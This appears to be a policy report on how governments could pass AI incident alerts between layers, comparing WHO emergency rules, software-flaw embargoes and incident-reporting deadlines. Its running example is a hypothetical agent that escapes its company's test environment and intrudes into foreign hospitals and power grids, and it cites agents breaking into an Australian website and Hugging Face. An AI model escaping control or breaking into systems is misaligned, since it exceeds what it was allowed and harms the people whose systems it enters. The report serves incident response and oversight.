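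The declaration had little effect at first. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month", in which most governments waited to see how serious the disease would become. By 11 March, when WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic, 114 countries had reported 118,000 cases. The alert system had lost days in early January and weeks after that, and governments lost about as much time again after they were warned.

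The Panel acknowledges that it judged these decisions with hindsight, but its main criticism is harder to dismiss. News about the outbreak moved online almost instantly, while the Regulations' confidentiality rules and verification process made WHO act much more slowly than the virus spread.

### The 2024 mpox declarations

On 13 August 2024, Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, declared a continental emergency over mpox, a viral disease then spreading in more than a dozen African countries. WHO declared an international emergency the next day.

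The African Union set up Africa CDC in 2016, partly because WHO had been slow to declare an emergency over Ebola. WHO's office in Guinea reported an outbreak in March 2014, but WHO declared an emergency only in August, after the virus had spread more widely. More than 11,000 people in West Africa died. In 2022 the African Union gave the agency the power to declare emergencies itself. Africa CDC's director said in 2024 that Africa had to act "alone rather than relying on WHO".

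There is only weak evidence that the regional declaration forced WHO to act. WHO's director-general had announced on 7 August that he would convene an emergency committee, and it met on 14 August. The regional declaration may have hurried WHO, or it may simply have come a day earlier. Health officials had been following the outbreak for months, so neither declaration gave governments their first news of it. Both were mainly calls for money, vaccines and staff.

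Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* summarises work by the legal scholar Roojin Habibi, who sees regional declarations as a route to greater African self-reliance but also sees pitfalls. Two bodies with separate powers can confuse governments about whose alarm counts. Africa CDC's statute didn't define a continental emergency or set criteria for one, so the experts advising on mpox had to write their own. During the negotiations on the Regulations, a WHO review committee warned that a regional level of alarm could duplicate the existing one. In September 2024 Africa CDC and WHO agreed on a joint response plan with a single budget, which removed some of the overlap.

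For AI, the case suggests that an inner layer can safely act first if it does so in public. Governments outside Africa could read the declaration the day it appeared, which they couldn't have done with an alert sent through a closed network.

### The cost of reporting

The Regulations reward a government for notifying WHO, but other governments can punish it for doing so. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* separates a state's capacity to detect an outbreak from its willingness to tell other countries. Training and laboratories help with capacity, but willingness depends on how a government expects reporting to affect its exports and tourism.

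When WHO declared the emergency in January 2020, its committee recommended no travel restrictions. By 23 March, according to *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*, 174 countries, territories and areas had imposed them. In November 2021, South African scientists reported a new variant of the virus, later called Omicron, and several governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants.

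A simple model shows when a government should still report. Suppose that reporting costs it T in lost trade and travel. If it stays silent, there is a probability q that the news gets out anyway, in which case it loses T and suffers a further penalty P for having hidden the outbreak. Silence then costs q × (T + P) on average, so a government that considers only its own losses will report when

T < q × (T + P), or P / T > (1 − q) / q.

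If the news gets out nine times in ten, a penalty of about a ninth of the trade loss is enough. If it gets out only one time in five, the penalty must be four times the trade loss. WHO can't impose penalties, so its power to collect unofficial reports helps partly by raising the chance that news gets out. Limits on travel bans would help by reducing the trade loss, but Phelan and Gostin list such bans among the problems that the 2024 amendments left unsolved. The Regulations still let states impose restrictions beyond what WHO recommends. The only change to the article on these restrictions that survived the negotiations gives the director-general a role in helping the governments concerned settle their differences.

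### Taiwan

The Regulations create rights and duties for "States Parties", and Taiwan isn't one. Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it, and it isn't a member of WHO. *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* (Su and Han, 2020) describes its response to the pandemic from outside the organisation.

Taiwan's disease-control agency was still one of the first to write to WHO on 31 December 2019, using the Regulations' reporting system. Taiwan's government later argued that the e-mail should have alerted WHO to possible spread between people, because it mentioned that patients were in isolation. WHO regarded it as a request for information. Other sources had reported the same cluster that day, so the e-mail is poor evidence that WHO ignored a clear warning.

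The case does show that a hub can receive information from a territory to which it has no obligations. WHO may assess a report from anyone, including officials in Taipei, but its duty to send alerts covers only the parties. Whether and how quickly Taiwan gets an answer depends on practical arrangements that the Regulations do not guarantee. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a hub for AI alerts that recognised only UN members would leave out a government unusually well placed to observe the industry.

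### What an AI hub could collect by itself

WHO finds many outbreaks by scanning public sources with software and having staff check the results. An AI hub could start the same way. The OECD already gathers press reports of AI incidents in a public database, but it neither asks governments to confirm them nor sends warnings.

Developers' published accounts of incidents and tests would give a hub the most detail. If a company disclosed that its agents had hacked into websites, the hub could immediately ask the company's home government which other countries the agents had reached. But companies choose when to publish, often after they have fixed the problem, so these accounts would usually come late.

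National cybersecurity agencies would hear sooner, since victims report to them. In the case of the runaway agent, B's agency sees an intruder in the hospital, D's sees one in the power grid, and neither has reason to share its report with the other. A hub that received both reports might notice that the intruders used the same accounts or the same flaw. The health rule on dangers from abroad would work well here. It would require a state that found traces of a foreign intruder to tell the hub within 24 hours, whether or not it knew an AI agent was responsible.

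If an independent researcher showed that the software in E's ministries had the same weakness that the agent exploited in D, the hub could warn E without waiting for A. Researchers who test commercial systems sometimes risk legal action from the companies, so the hub would need to be able to keep their names confidential, as WHO can.

After receiving the reports from B and D, the hub would ask A to verify them. A would have 24 hours to confirm or deny that one of its companies ran the agent. If A didn't answer, the hub would send every member a notice that listed the known facts and stated that A had not confirmed them. C would then have a reason to search its own systems, where it would find the agent.

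Verification would be less reliable than it is for disease. WHO could check China's answers against cases in Thailand and Japan. A's government might honestly reply that it knew of no incident, because the company hadn't told it. The hub would then have to decide whether to believe that denial over two intrusion reports. It should state whose evidence each claim rests on and avoid repeating a government's reassurance as its own finding, as WHO came close to doing on 14 January 2020.

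### Why states might refuse

Governments accepted only the word "should" after a pandemic that killed millions, so they are unlikely to give an untried AI hub stronger powers. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, rejected the health amendments, and President Trump ordered it to withdraw from WHO. Phelan and Gostin treat leaving WHO as separate from leaving the Regulations, but the order suggests that Washington might also resist a similar body for AI.

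Other objections are particular to AI. If the hub asked A about an intruder, A would learn what D's defenders had seen, and D would learn from A's reply how closely A watches its companies. Intelligence agencies try to find out both. China and the United States would each worry that the hub's staff might pass such details to the other. Health officials have secrets too, but knowing the genome of a virus in one country rarely helps another country attack the first.

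A hub that accepts unofficial reports can also receive false ones. A rival government or a competing company could submit forged logs and force A to spend a day answering. If the hub then circulated the claim, the accused company might lose customers over an incident that never happened. WHO can ask a laboratory to test a sample, whereas A might have to hand over private records to clear its company's name, and it could reasonably refuse. Requiring two independent sources before the hub circulated a report would reduce this danger but delay warnings about incidents that only one victim had noticed.

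For AI, the equivalent of a travel ban is a ban on the company's products. A regulator can order a chatbot blocked within hours. The loss would fall on a few firms with good access to their own government, and they would press that government to say nothing. Since many AI incidents are hard to detect from outside, q is probably low, and governments would often gain by staying silent. A hub would help most where q is low, but those are also the cases where governments have the most to lose by letting it investigate.

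A narrower power might be acceptable. The hub could take reports only from official bodies, such as national cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes, which would make forgeries less likely. It could use these reports to question governments in confidence, and tell other members only if a government failed to reply in time or a second country reported the same intruder. This would leave out the journalists and doctors who gave WHO its fastest warning in 2019. But the hub would still warn C in the runaway agent case, because the reports from B and D would be enough.

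## Limiting how long an inner group may hold a warning: software flaws

Every state that a radioactive cloud or a virus could reach gains from hearing about it sooner, but a warning about a software flaw can also help attackers. Criminals can use a warning about an unfixed flaw to break in within hours, while a large organisation may need weeks to update its computers. People who find flaws therefore usually tell a small group first and agree on a date when everyone else will hear. They have used such hold periods for decades, and some have ended badly.

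### AI incidents that justify a delay

Delaying a warning makes sense only if the warning would teach attackers something they could use before the recipients could protect themselves. Suppose the runaway agent got into D's power grid through an unfixed flaw in the control software. A notice describing the flaw would let criminals copy the break-in. But A can tell everyone, without helping intruders, that the agent has escaped and which company runs it.

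A jailbreak, a prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules, can raise the same problem. If someone finds one that gets several companies' models to help with chemical weapons, the companies need time to block it. Engineers may do this within days for models that run on the companies' own servers, and users don't have to install anything. But nobody can change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Withholding the warning until those copies were fixed would mean withholding it forever, so governments would have to decide whether anyone beyond a few specialists should ever learn the method.

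Most AI incidents involve nothing that needs to be kept secret. Criminals who clone voices to rob pensioners already know how to do it, and a warning about a hospital scheduling system that mixes up patients would not help attackers. In such cases a delay mainly spares a company or a ministry embarrassment. Officials can test a request for delay by asking which sentence of the notice would help an attacker, then sending the notice without that sentence.

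When model weights are stolen, police may want a few hours of secrecy so that the thief doesn't learn the company has noticed. That is a reason to delay a public notice, but not to keep a confidential alert from allies who could search for the copy.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker. The two agree on a date to publish a fix and a description of the flaw, and the maker prepares the fix. Until that date the flaw is under embargo, which means everyone who knows about it has promised to keep it secret. Many products share code, so other companies may have to join the embargo to prepare their own fixes.

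Bodies that handle many reports set limits in advance, so that a slow company can't postpone the date indefinitely. The shortest limit in the table comes from Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, the rules for linux-distros, a private mailing list for people who package the free operating system Linux for users. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates between finders and companies, sets out its limit in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Google Project Zero (2019) explains the deadlines of a Google team that looks for flaws in any company's software.

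| Body | Normal limit | When it is shorter | When it is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| linux-distros | 14 days | Openwall prefers less than 7 days | No extensions |
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | Attackers are using the flaw, or the threat is especially serious | The fix requires changes to a standard or to core parts of an operating system |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days; if a fix comes in time, 30 days after the fix | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw | Up to 14 days if the maker commits to a fix in that time |

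The 14-day and 90-day limits cover different work. Project Zero's 90 days start when the maker learns of the flaw, and give it time to write a fix. For flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the finder must wait for a fix before telling linux-distros, so members use the 14 days to prepare updates for their own users. An AI alert involves both kinds of work, because a company needs time to repair its system and governments then need time to tell hospitals and power companies what to do.

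Google's Project Zero adopted deadlines because its researchers had spent more than a decade letting companies choose the date, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. By July 2025 the team had handled 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and had published only 95 before users had a fix. This is Project Zero's own account, and it has no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some companies deal with its reports first and put off those without a deadline, so a deadline may speed up some fixes by slowing others.

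Openwall also publishes how long embargoes last. From January to October 2026, linux-distros received 139 reports, and the median time to publication was just under seven days. Some reports took much longer than 14 days to be published, often because somebody posted late about a flaw that was already public elsewhere. The longest delay, almost 58 days, was for a report eventually posted with the label "AI slop". The embargo on Dirty Frag, a flaw that let ordinary users take full control of a Linux computer, was meant to last five days but ended after about four hours. A week later another Linux embargo, planned for several days, lasted less than three and a half hours.

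CERT/CC and Project Zero disagree about who should learn of a flaw before it is made public. CERT/CC may inform trusted people who can help with the solution, and operators of critical infrastructure if it thinks they are at risk. Project Zero normally refuses requests for early notice from affected organisations, because wider sharing has led to leaks, slower fixes and arbitrary choices about whom to include. A government with an AI alert faces the same choice. Telling a power company early may prevent an outage, but the warning may leak before other companies are ready.

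### Announcing a flaw without its details

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The announcement gives the company, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the maker of a component often has a fix long before the companies that build the component into phones or computers pass it on. If those companies know that a fix is coming, they can ask for it.

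Willis accepted that the announcements would bring unwelcome attention to makers whose flaws nobody else can fix. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the pressure on companies but warned that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also noted that Google benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products.

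On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 flaws still within their deadline and six past it. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Android or Google's Pixel phones, which doesn't suggest that the team is easier on Google. Anyone can see from the page that a company is late, which is impossible when only an inner group knows that a warning exists.

A government could use the same format for AI alerts, but it would have to add a step that recipients can take. A notice telling E's ministries that their software has a serious flaw, with details to follow in three days, would alarm them without helping them much. If it also advises them to block outside connections until then, E can protect itself without understanding the flaw.

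### Embargoes when AI finds the flaws

An embargo protects users only until attackers find the flaw themselves. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) started a debate among open-source developers about whether embargoes still protect users, now that researchers use AI models to search code and send in large numbers of reports. Two days later the Linux maintainer greg k-h (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to fix it.

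Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed that anyone who finds a Linux kernel flaw with AI help must treat it as public. The finder should still withhold the reproducer, the code that triggers the flaw, and mention only that it exists so that maintainers can ask for it. The kernel documentation now includes the rule.

GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, judged immediate publication too harsh on volunteers who would feel pressure to fix flaws urgently. For flaws reported from August 2026, it cut the time they can be kept private from 90 days to 30, partly because outside contributors often start work only once a flaw is public.

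A fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, a blog post by jefftk, describes a developer who repaired a Linux flaw in public code but told only a closed list why the repair mattered. Someone else read the change, understood what it fixed and published the explanation, which ended the embargo.

How long a flaw stays secret depends heavily on the chance of rediscovery. If r is the chance that an outsider finds the flaw on any given day, the chance that it stays secret for h days is (1 − r)^h. With r at 1%, that chance is 87% for 14 days and 40% for 90 days. With r at 20%, it is 51% for three days and 4% for 14 days.

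r is probably high for a flaw that a runaway agent found by itself, because other customers can run the same model and some may give it a similar task. A's government should assume it has days at most, even if the company needs a month to write a fix.

### The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month.

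The company reports once, through a platform run by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA. The notice goes to the national response team in the company's main EU location, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The team must then forward it "without delay" to the teams of all member states where the product is on sale. A layered AI alert system needs a similar rule for passing warnings on.

The team may delay forwarding in exceptional circumstances. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows this only if forwarding would do more harm than good and restrictions on the recipients wouldn't solve the problem. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

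- The company expects to release a fix or protective instructions within 72 hours. If it doesn't, the team must forward the notice.
- The notice contains enough for attackers to exploit the flaw, especially if they would need little skill. The delay may last until a fix or instructions exist.
- A partial notice gives the other teams what they need to protect their countries. The rest follows once a fix or instructions exist.
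- The team learned of the flaw as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure, and the parties haven't yet agreed to release it.

A team may also withhold a notice from a particular country's team if that team has suffered a break-in or can't keep secrets, and it may stop using the platform if the platform has been hacked. A team that delays must immediately tell ENISA why it is delaying and when it intends to forward the notice.

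In *CRA Vulnerability Reports* (2025), written while the European Commission was drafting these rules, Austria's national response team, CERT.at, argued against most delays. It said the sensitivity of a notice is rarely a reason to keep it from national teams, which handle secrets every day. It also objected to waiting for an imminent fix, because companies had too often promised one for "tomorrow" and not delivered. The Commission kept that reason for delay but attached the 72-hour limit, so a broken promise can delay a notice by three days at most. The other conditions have no limit in days, so if a fix takes six months, a team could withhold all or part of a notice for that long and still comply. ENISA can recommend that a team release a notice but can't order it to.

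The Act would help less with the runaway agent than it seems. The duty to report a flaw starts when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. A company could argue that an agent nobody told to attack anything isn't a malicious actor, although the separate duty to report severe incidents might still apply. The Act also doesn't require any team to tell E's government if E is outside the EU.

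### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in computer processors that let one program read another's data. They were most dangerous in cloud computing, where customers share machines. Google's Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about them on 1 June 2017. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria, soon found Meltdown independently and joined the embargo. By Project Zero's count, the flaws became public 216 days after its report, the longest of the ten exceptions it has made to its deadlines.

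The chipmakers brought in companies that could help build fixes, such as Microsoft and Amazon. According to The Wall Street Journal, Intel also told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba before it told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of the free operating system OpenBSD also found out when the public did, and the developers of FreeBSD, a similar system, had only a few days' notice.

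The group planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers had to change the kernel in public, and outsiders noticed a large, urgent change with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote publicly that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and his explanation hinted at the flaw. The technology site The Register published a story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day.

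The embargo protected users for seven months, and nobody has found evidence of attacks during that time. Its main failure was in the choice of members. CERT/CC, whose job is to advise everyone else, was left out. It first advised the public to replace the processor, but soon changed this to installing updates. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed the government because it saw no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. But a government needs time to protect its own computers before attacks begin.

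A similar AI embargo might cover a weakness common to many companies' models. The companies would probably first tell large customers and partners who could help with a fix, so a foreign cloud provider might hear before the governments of most countries at risk. Requiring companies to tell their home government first would close part of this gap, but it wouldn't help the other governments.

### Microsoft's early-warning programme

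Microsoft gives selected security companies technical details of flaws shortly before it releases fixes, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In July 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before the first fixes came out. They broke into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft attributed attacks to groups based in China, but the Chinese government denied the accusation.

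Microsoft had sent its partners details of the flaws in the two weeks before the fixes, and it investigated whether a partner had leaked them. The evidence for a leak was the timing. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, so the attackers could also have learned of them some other way or found them independently. Microsoft has never publicly identified a source.

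In August, Microsoft confirmed that it had restricted the programme. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive sample attack code and would instead get a general written description when the fixes came out. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, so a Chinese partner could face pressure to share information it had promised Microsoft it would keep secret.

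The restriction made a leak less damaging, but customers of the Chinese security companies now get protection later than others. Governments in an AI alert system could similarly protect secrets by giving some members less information without expelling them.

### Originator control and the Traffic Light Protocol

Originator control, the rule that a recipient needs the sender's consent to pass information on, is also used outside intelligence work. Members of the linux-distros list may use a report only to protect their own systems and users, and may not share it or hint at it outside their team without the finder's approval. A member who causes a leak must tell the finder and the list immediately.

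Computer-security teams more often use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that gives permission in advance. FIRST, an international association of response teams, maintains the definitions:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows sharing inside the recipient's organisation with people who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with the organisation's clients who need to know.
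- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's wider professional community, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR allows sharing with anyone.

A label also sets out how a recipient may use information without spreading it. CERT.at gives the example of a script that finds vulnerable computers. If the script is sent under AMBER+STRICT, each national team can search its own country and warn the owners, but the script stays inside the teams because attackers could use it for mass break-ins.

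Both systems can leave a third state in danger. Suppose that at 18:00 on Friday, A tells its ally B that the agent entered B's hospital through a flaw in a remote-access program. The message is marked AMBER+STRICT. B's officials disconnect the hospital's copy within an hour. They also know that E's ministries run the same program, because a company in B sells it to them, but they need A's permission to tell E. When they ask for it, A's duty officer has to consult the company that runs the agent, and its lawyers reply at 10:00 on Monday. By then, B has had the warning for 64 hours, during which E's ministries have remained exposed.

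Strictly, the label covers only A's message, so if B finds traces of the intruder in the hospital's records, B can tell E about them. But B looked there because A told it to, and A may see the call to E as a breach. B may decide not to tell E so that A keeps sending it alerts.

### Rules for holding an AI alert

These cases suggest four rules that governments could combine.

The inner group could have a fixed hold period of 72 hours, counted from when the first government in the group learns of the incident. This is the EU's limit for an imminent fix, and it should usually be enough time to stop an agent and write temporary protective instructions, even if a full repair takes longer. The objection is that no single number fits every case. Fixing Spectre and Meltdown took many companies months of work, while a flaw found by an AI model may stay secret for only a day. Some holders will also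 use all the time they have. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, took the full 14 days for all three of their embargoes on linux-distros in the first half of 2026.

**Extension only with recorded reasons.** Before the period ends, a government that wants more time would send the hub its reasons and a new end date. The hub would publish the number of extensions and the reasons once the danger had passed. Project Zero lists every exception it has made, only ten in 2,103 cases. But a government that judges its own reasons will usually accept them. Giving the hub a veto would be stricter, but its staff would need the details to use it well, and the details could then leak from the hub too.

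**A short notice to all, with details for a few,** would immediately give everyone the protective step and the date when the details would follow. Each layer would receive at least the minimum content described earlier. Intelligence services already do something similar when they put a shareable summary below a "tear line" in a secret report. Project Zero argues that naming a product gives attackers little help, but that was easier to believe before AI tools made it so easy to search a program for flaws. If naming the product is too risky, the notice could name only a category, such as remote-access software. More ministries would then disconnect systems that had no flaw, and some would ignore the next notice.

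**An override when a third state is in danger.** B would ask A for permission to warn E. If A neither agreed nor gave a good reason to refuse within, say, 12 hours, B could send E the protective step anyway. In the Friday example, E would hear by Saturday morning instead of Monday. B still couldn't reveal the technical details or A's source. A may respond by telling B less next time, as Microsoft did with partners it thought might have to share its secrets. B might also claim a danger to E as an excuse for trading A's information. Limiting the override to the protective step reduces both problems, because A loses little if E learns only that it should disconnect a program.

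## Passing an alert through the layers, step by step

A hold period starts only once a government has an alert. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In both cases most of the delay came before any government could have warned another. A procedure for passing on alerts therefore has to begin inside the company.

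### Eight steps

Suppose again that the agent has escaped its company's control in state A and entered D's power grid. The warning passes through eight steps.

1. The company detects the incident. Monitoring software flags unusual traffic, and an engineer works out that the agent has left its test environment. The usual failure is that staff see the signal and explain it away, since agents do odd things in tests all the time. The sign is an earlier entry in the company's records, marked as needing no action.
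2. The company tells its government what it knows and when it expects to know more. Companies usually fail here by waiting for a complete account. The sign is a polished first notice that arrives weeks after the incident first appears in the company's records.
3. The government classifies the incident. Officials apply the thresholds they have agreed with other states and decide which layers need the warning. They tend to rate the damage so far and overlook who might misread the incident or suffer next. The sign is a file marked "low impact" that still contains unanswered questions.
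4. The national contact point sends the alert to D, to A's allies and to the hub. The usual failure is clearance, because lawyers, diplomats and a minister's advisers all want to read the text first. The sign is a message that went out hours after someone drafted it, in vaguer words.
5. Recipients acknowledge the alert. A named person at each contact point confirms having read it and says who will deal with it. Often a machine sends a receipt and nobody reads the message. The sign is an acknowledgement that comes back within seconds, with no questions after it.
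6. The hub relays the notice to every member as it stands. It fails when its list of contacts is out of date, or when its staff want more details before they forward anything. The sign is that the same members are missing from the list of confirmations every time.
7. Updates follow. A corrects what it got wrong and adds what it has learned. Senders often stop after the first message, when the pressure on them eases. The sign is that recipients start quoting newspapers in their questions.
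8. A closes the alert, after recipients confirm that they need nothing more. The usual failure is to close it when the agent has stopped, although E's ministries still run the faulty software. The sign is a closing notice that goes out before any recipient has reported a fix.

Some of these steps can overlap. The company can keep investigating while its government drafts the alert, and the hub can relay the notice before D has acknowledged it.

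### How long companies may take

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the EU's code of practice with the new American state laws and find that both increasingly call for the same kind of company safety policy. The deadlines for reporting an incident still differ considerably. The table adds three cybersecurity rules that an AI incident could trigger.

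| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | AI developers, to the Commission's AI Office | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; companies can use it to show that they meet a binding duty |
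| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices | 24 hours | In force since September 2026 |
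| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations | 24 hours | In force through national laws |
| China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Network operators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | In force since November 2025 |

Cybersecurity law sets the shortest deadlines, but they mostly bind organisations whose own networks or products an intruder has used. The developer of the AI system usually gets days or weeks, even though it may be the only one that knows where the intruder came from.

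All these deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so none of them shortens the time a company takes to notice. Most types of incident that SB 53 covers count only if they caused death or injury. Neither of the 2026 break-ins hurt anyone, so the AI rules in the table probably set no deadline for them. Reports under SB 53 go to a Californian office, which may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to.

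*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a single US deadline for reporting AI incidents. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and require other developers to fix the same weakness.

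Under this definition, an event can require a report before anyone is hurt, and the company already has a written list of what to look for. Ortega borrows the approach from American rules on nuclear plants, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also require reports of near misses. The definition could produce a very large number of reports, because people constantly find new ways around a model's safeguards and many of these would weaken some claim.

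A bigger problem is that the proposal covers only systems released to the public. Both break-ins happened during internal work, and the Hugging Face agents ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Ortega mentions that developers could also write such cases for internal use, which looks like the more urgent need after 2026.

Australia may be the next country to set a deadline. A rapid government review of the Medicare case recommended that ministers "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. It will create a regulator and require companies to report hacks, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026), but the recommendations contain no reporting rule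 or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

A legal deadline doesn't guarantee a prompt report. Services Australia, which runs Medicare's payments, must tell the privacy regulator about serious data breaches. Australia's federal auditor found that in 117 of 165 cases over seven years, the agency reported the breach 50 or more days after learning of it, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

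### One office for several channels

Once A's government knows, someone has to warn D, the allies and the hub. If a different office handles each channel, D may hear from the treasury that the agent has stopped while allies hear from the cybersecurity agency that it hasn't. A single office with access to every channel can give them all the same facts.

The United States has run such an office since 1988. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, so that routine notices about weapons would not have to go through embassies or the leaders' hotline. Officers staff the American centre, part of the State Department, around the clock. Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

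The American centre later began exchanging military notices with members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and handling launch notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles with more than 140 member states. One office can therefore notify Moscow of a test over the bilateral link and most of the world through the Code. In 2013 the two governments extended the link to cover serious cyber incidents. American newspapers later reported that Washington used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election.

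In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the notices it required. But Russia said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. That agreement had a separate legal basis, so it could stay in force and the same officers could go on exchanging messages. An AI channel would likewise be safer with its own agreement, even if it shared an office with other channels.

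Unlike officers who send missile launch notices, officers at an AI contact point would need the phone number of someone on duty at each large developer, because a government knows its own launch plans but not what a company's agent is doing. They would also need authority to send a short first notice without a minister's approval.

The office would also have to keep its sources separate. If an ally has sent it details under originator control, an officer writing the notice for the hub should use only the company's report. The main drawback of a single office is that one cautious supervisor or a power cut can stop every channel at once. A second site and a deputy with the same authority reduce that risk.

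### Four onward rules

The contact point also needs a rule for passing the alert on, and four are worth comparing. A could tell only D, tell D and its allies first and everyone else after a hold period, or tell all the layers at once. Under the fourth rule, A would also tell all the layers at once, and the hub would have the power to act on reports from others.

The table below gives the hours until each state knows, counted from the moment the company tells A's government. B is A's ally, while C and E have no link to A except through the hub. The figures are illustrative and depend on these assumptions:

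- A's government takes 4 hours to classify the incident.
- A message takes 1 hour to reach a contact point and find a reader.
- The hub takes 2 more hours to relay it.
- The hold period is 72 hours, and the hub already has the notice when it ends.
- A state that nobody warns learns from the press after ten days, or 240 hours.
- A hub that can act alone has matching reports from two victims by hour 36, and gives A 24 hours to reply before it relays them.

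| Onward rule | D, a rival | B, an ally | C, an affected outsider | E, an unaffected outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral link only | 5 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Inner group first, then a 72-hour hold | 5 | 5 | 74 | 74 |
| All layers at once | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| All layers at once, and the hub can act alone | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Any of the first three rules, if A says nothing | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
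| The fourth rule, if A says nothing | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

D hears about the alert at hour 5 under every rule, as long as A is willing to call. Adding the other layers doesn't delay the call that might prevent retaliation, provided A doesn't wait to agree on a common text.

The hold period delays the alert to C and E by 67 hours. If it applies only to technical details and everyone gets the essential protective step at once, C and E receive that step at hour 7 and the technical details at hour 74.

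Giving the hub its own powers makes no difference when A is open about the incident. If A stays silent, those powers bring the warning forward from hour 240 to hour 62. The earlier warning contains less information, because the hub can report only that several intrusions match and that A hasn't explained them.

The gain from telling everyone at once depends on how quickly A classifies the incident. If A took 48 hours instead of 4, C would hear at hour 51 under the third rule. Under the second rule, C would still hear at hour 74, because the hold period runs from when A first learned of the incident. The advantage would shrink from 67 hours to 23. D would wait 49 hours, which is a more serious loss.

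### When a relay fails

The table assumes that everyone forwards what they should. Suppose instead that A's alerts pass through two relays, B and then a regional body, before reaching C, and that each relay forwards 80% of the alerts it receives. C then gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of A's alerts.

A second route, such as a hub that sends notices straight to C, halves the number of missed alerts even if it works only half the time. C then misses an alert only when both routes fail, which happens in 0.36 × 0.5 = 18% of cases, so 82% arrive.

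That sum holds only if the two routes fail for unrelated reasons. If whatever stops the first route always stops the second as well, C still gets 64%. In between, let s be the share of the first route's failures that also disable the second. The chance that an alert arrives is then

0.64 + 0.36 × (1 − s) × 0.5.

With s at one half, it is 73%.

Both routes can easily fail for the same reason. The same officer may have to approve both messages, or both may depend on a cloud provider that the agent has disrupted. B and the regional body may also keep quiet because A has asked them to. Governments that want an independent second route should give it a different sender, such as a victim's cybersecurity agency, and run it over different equipment.

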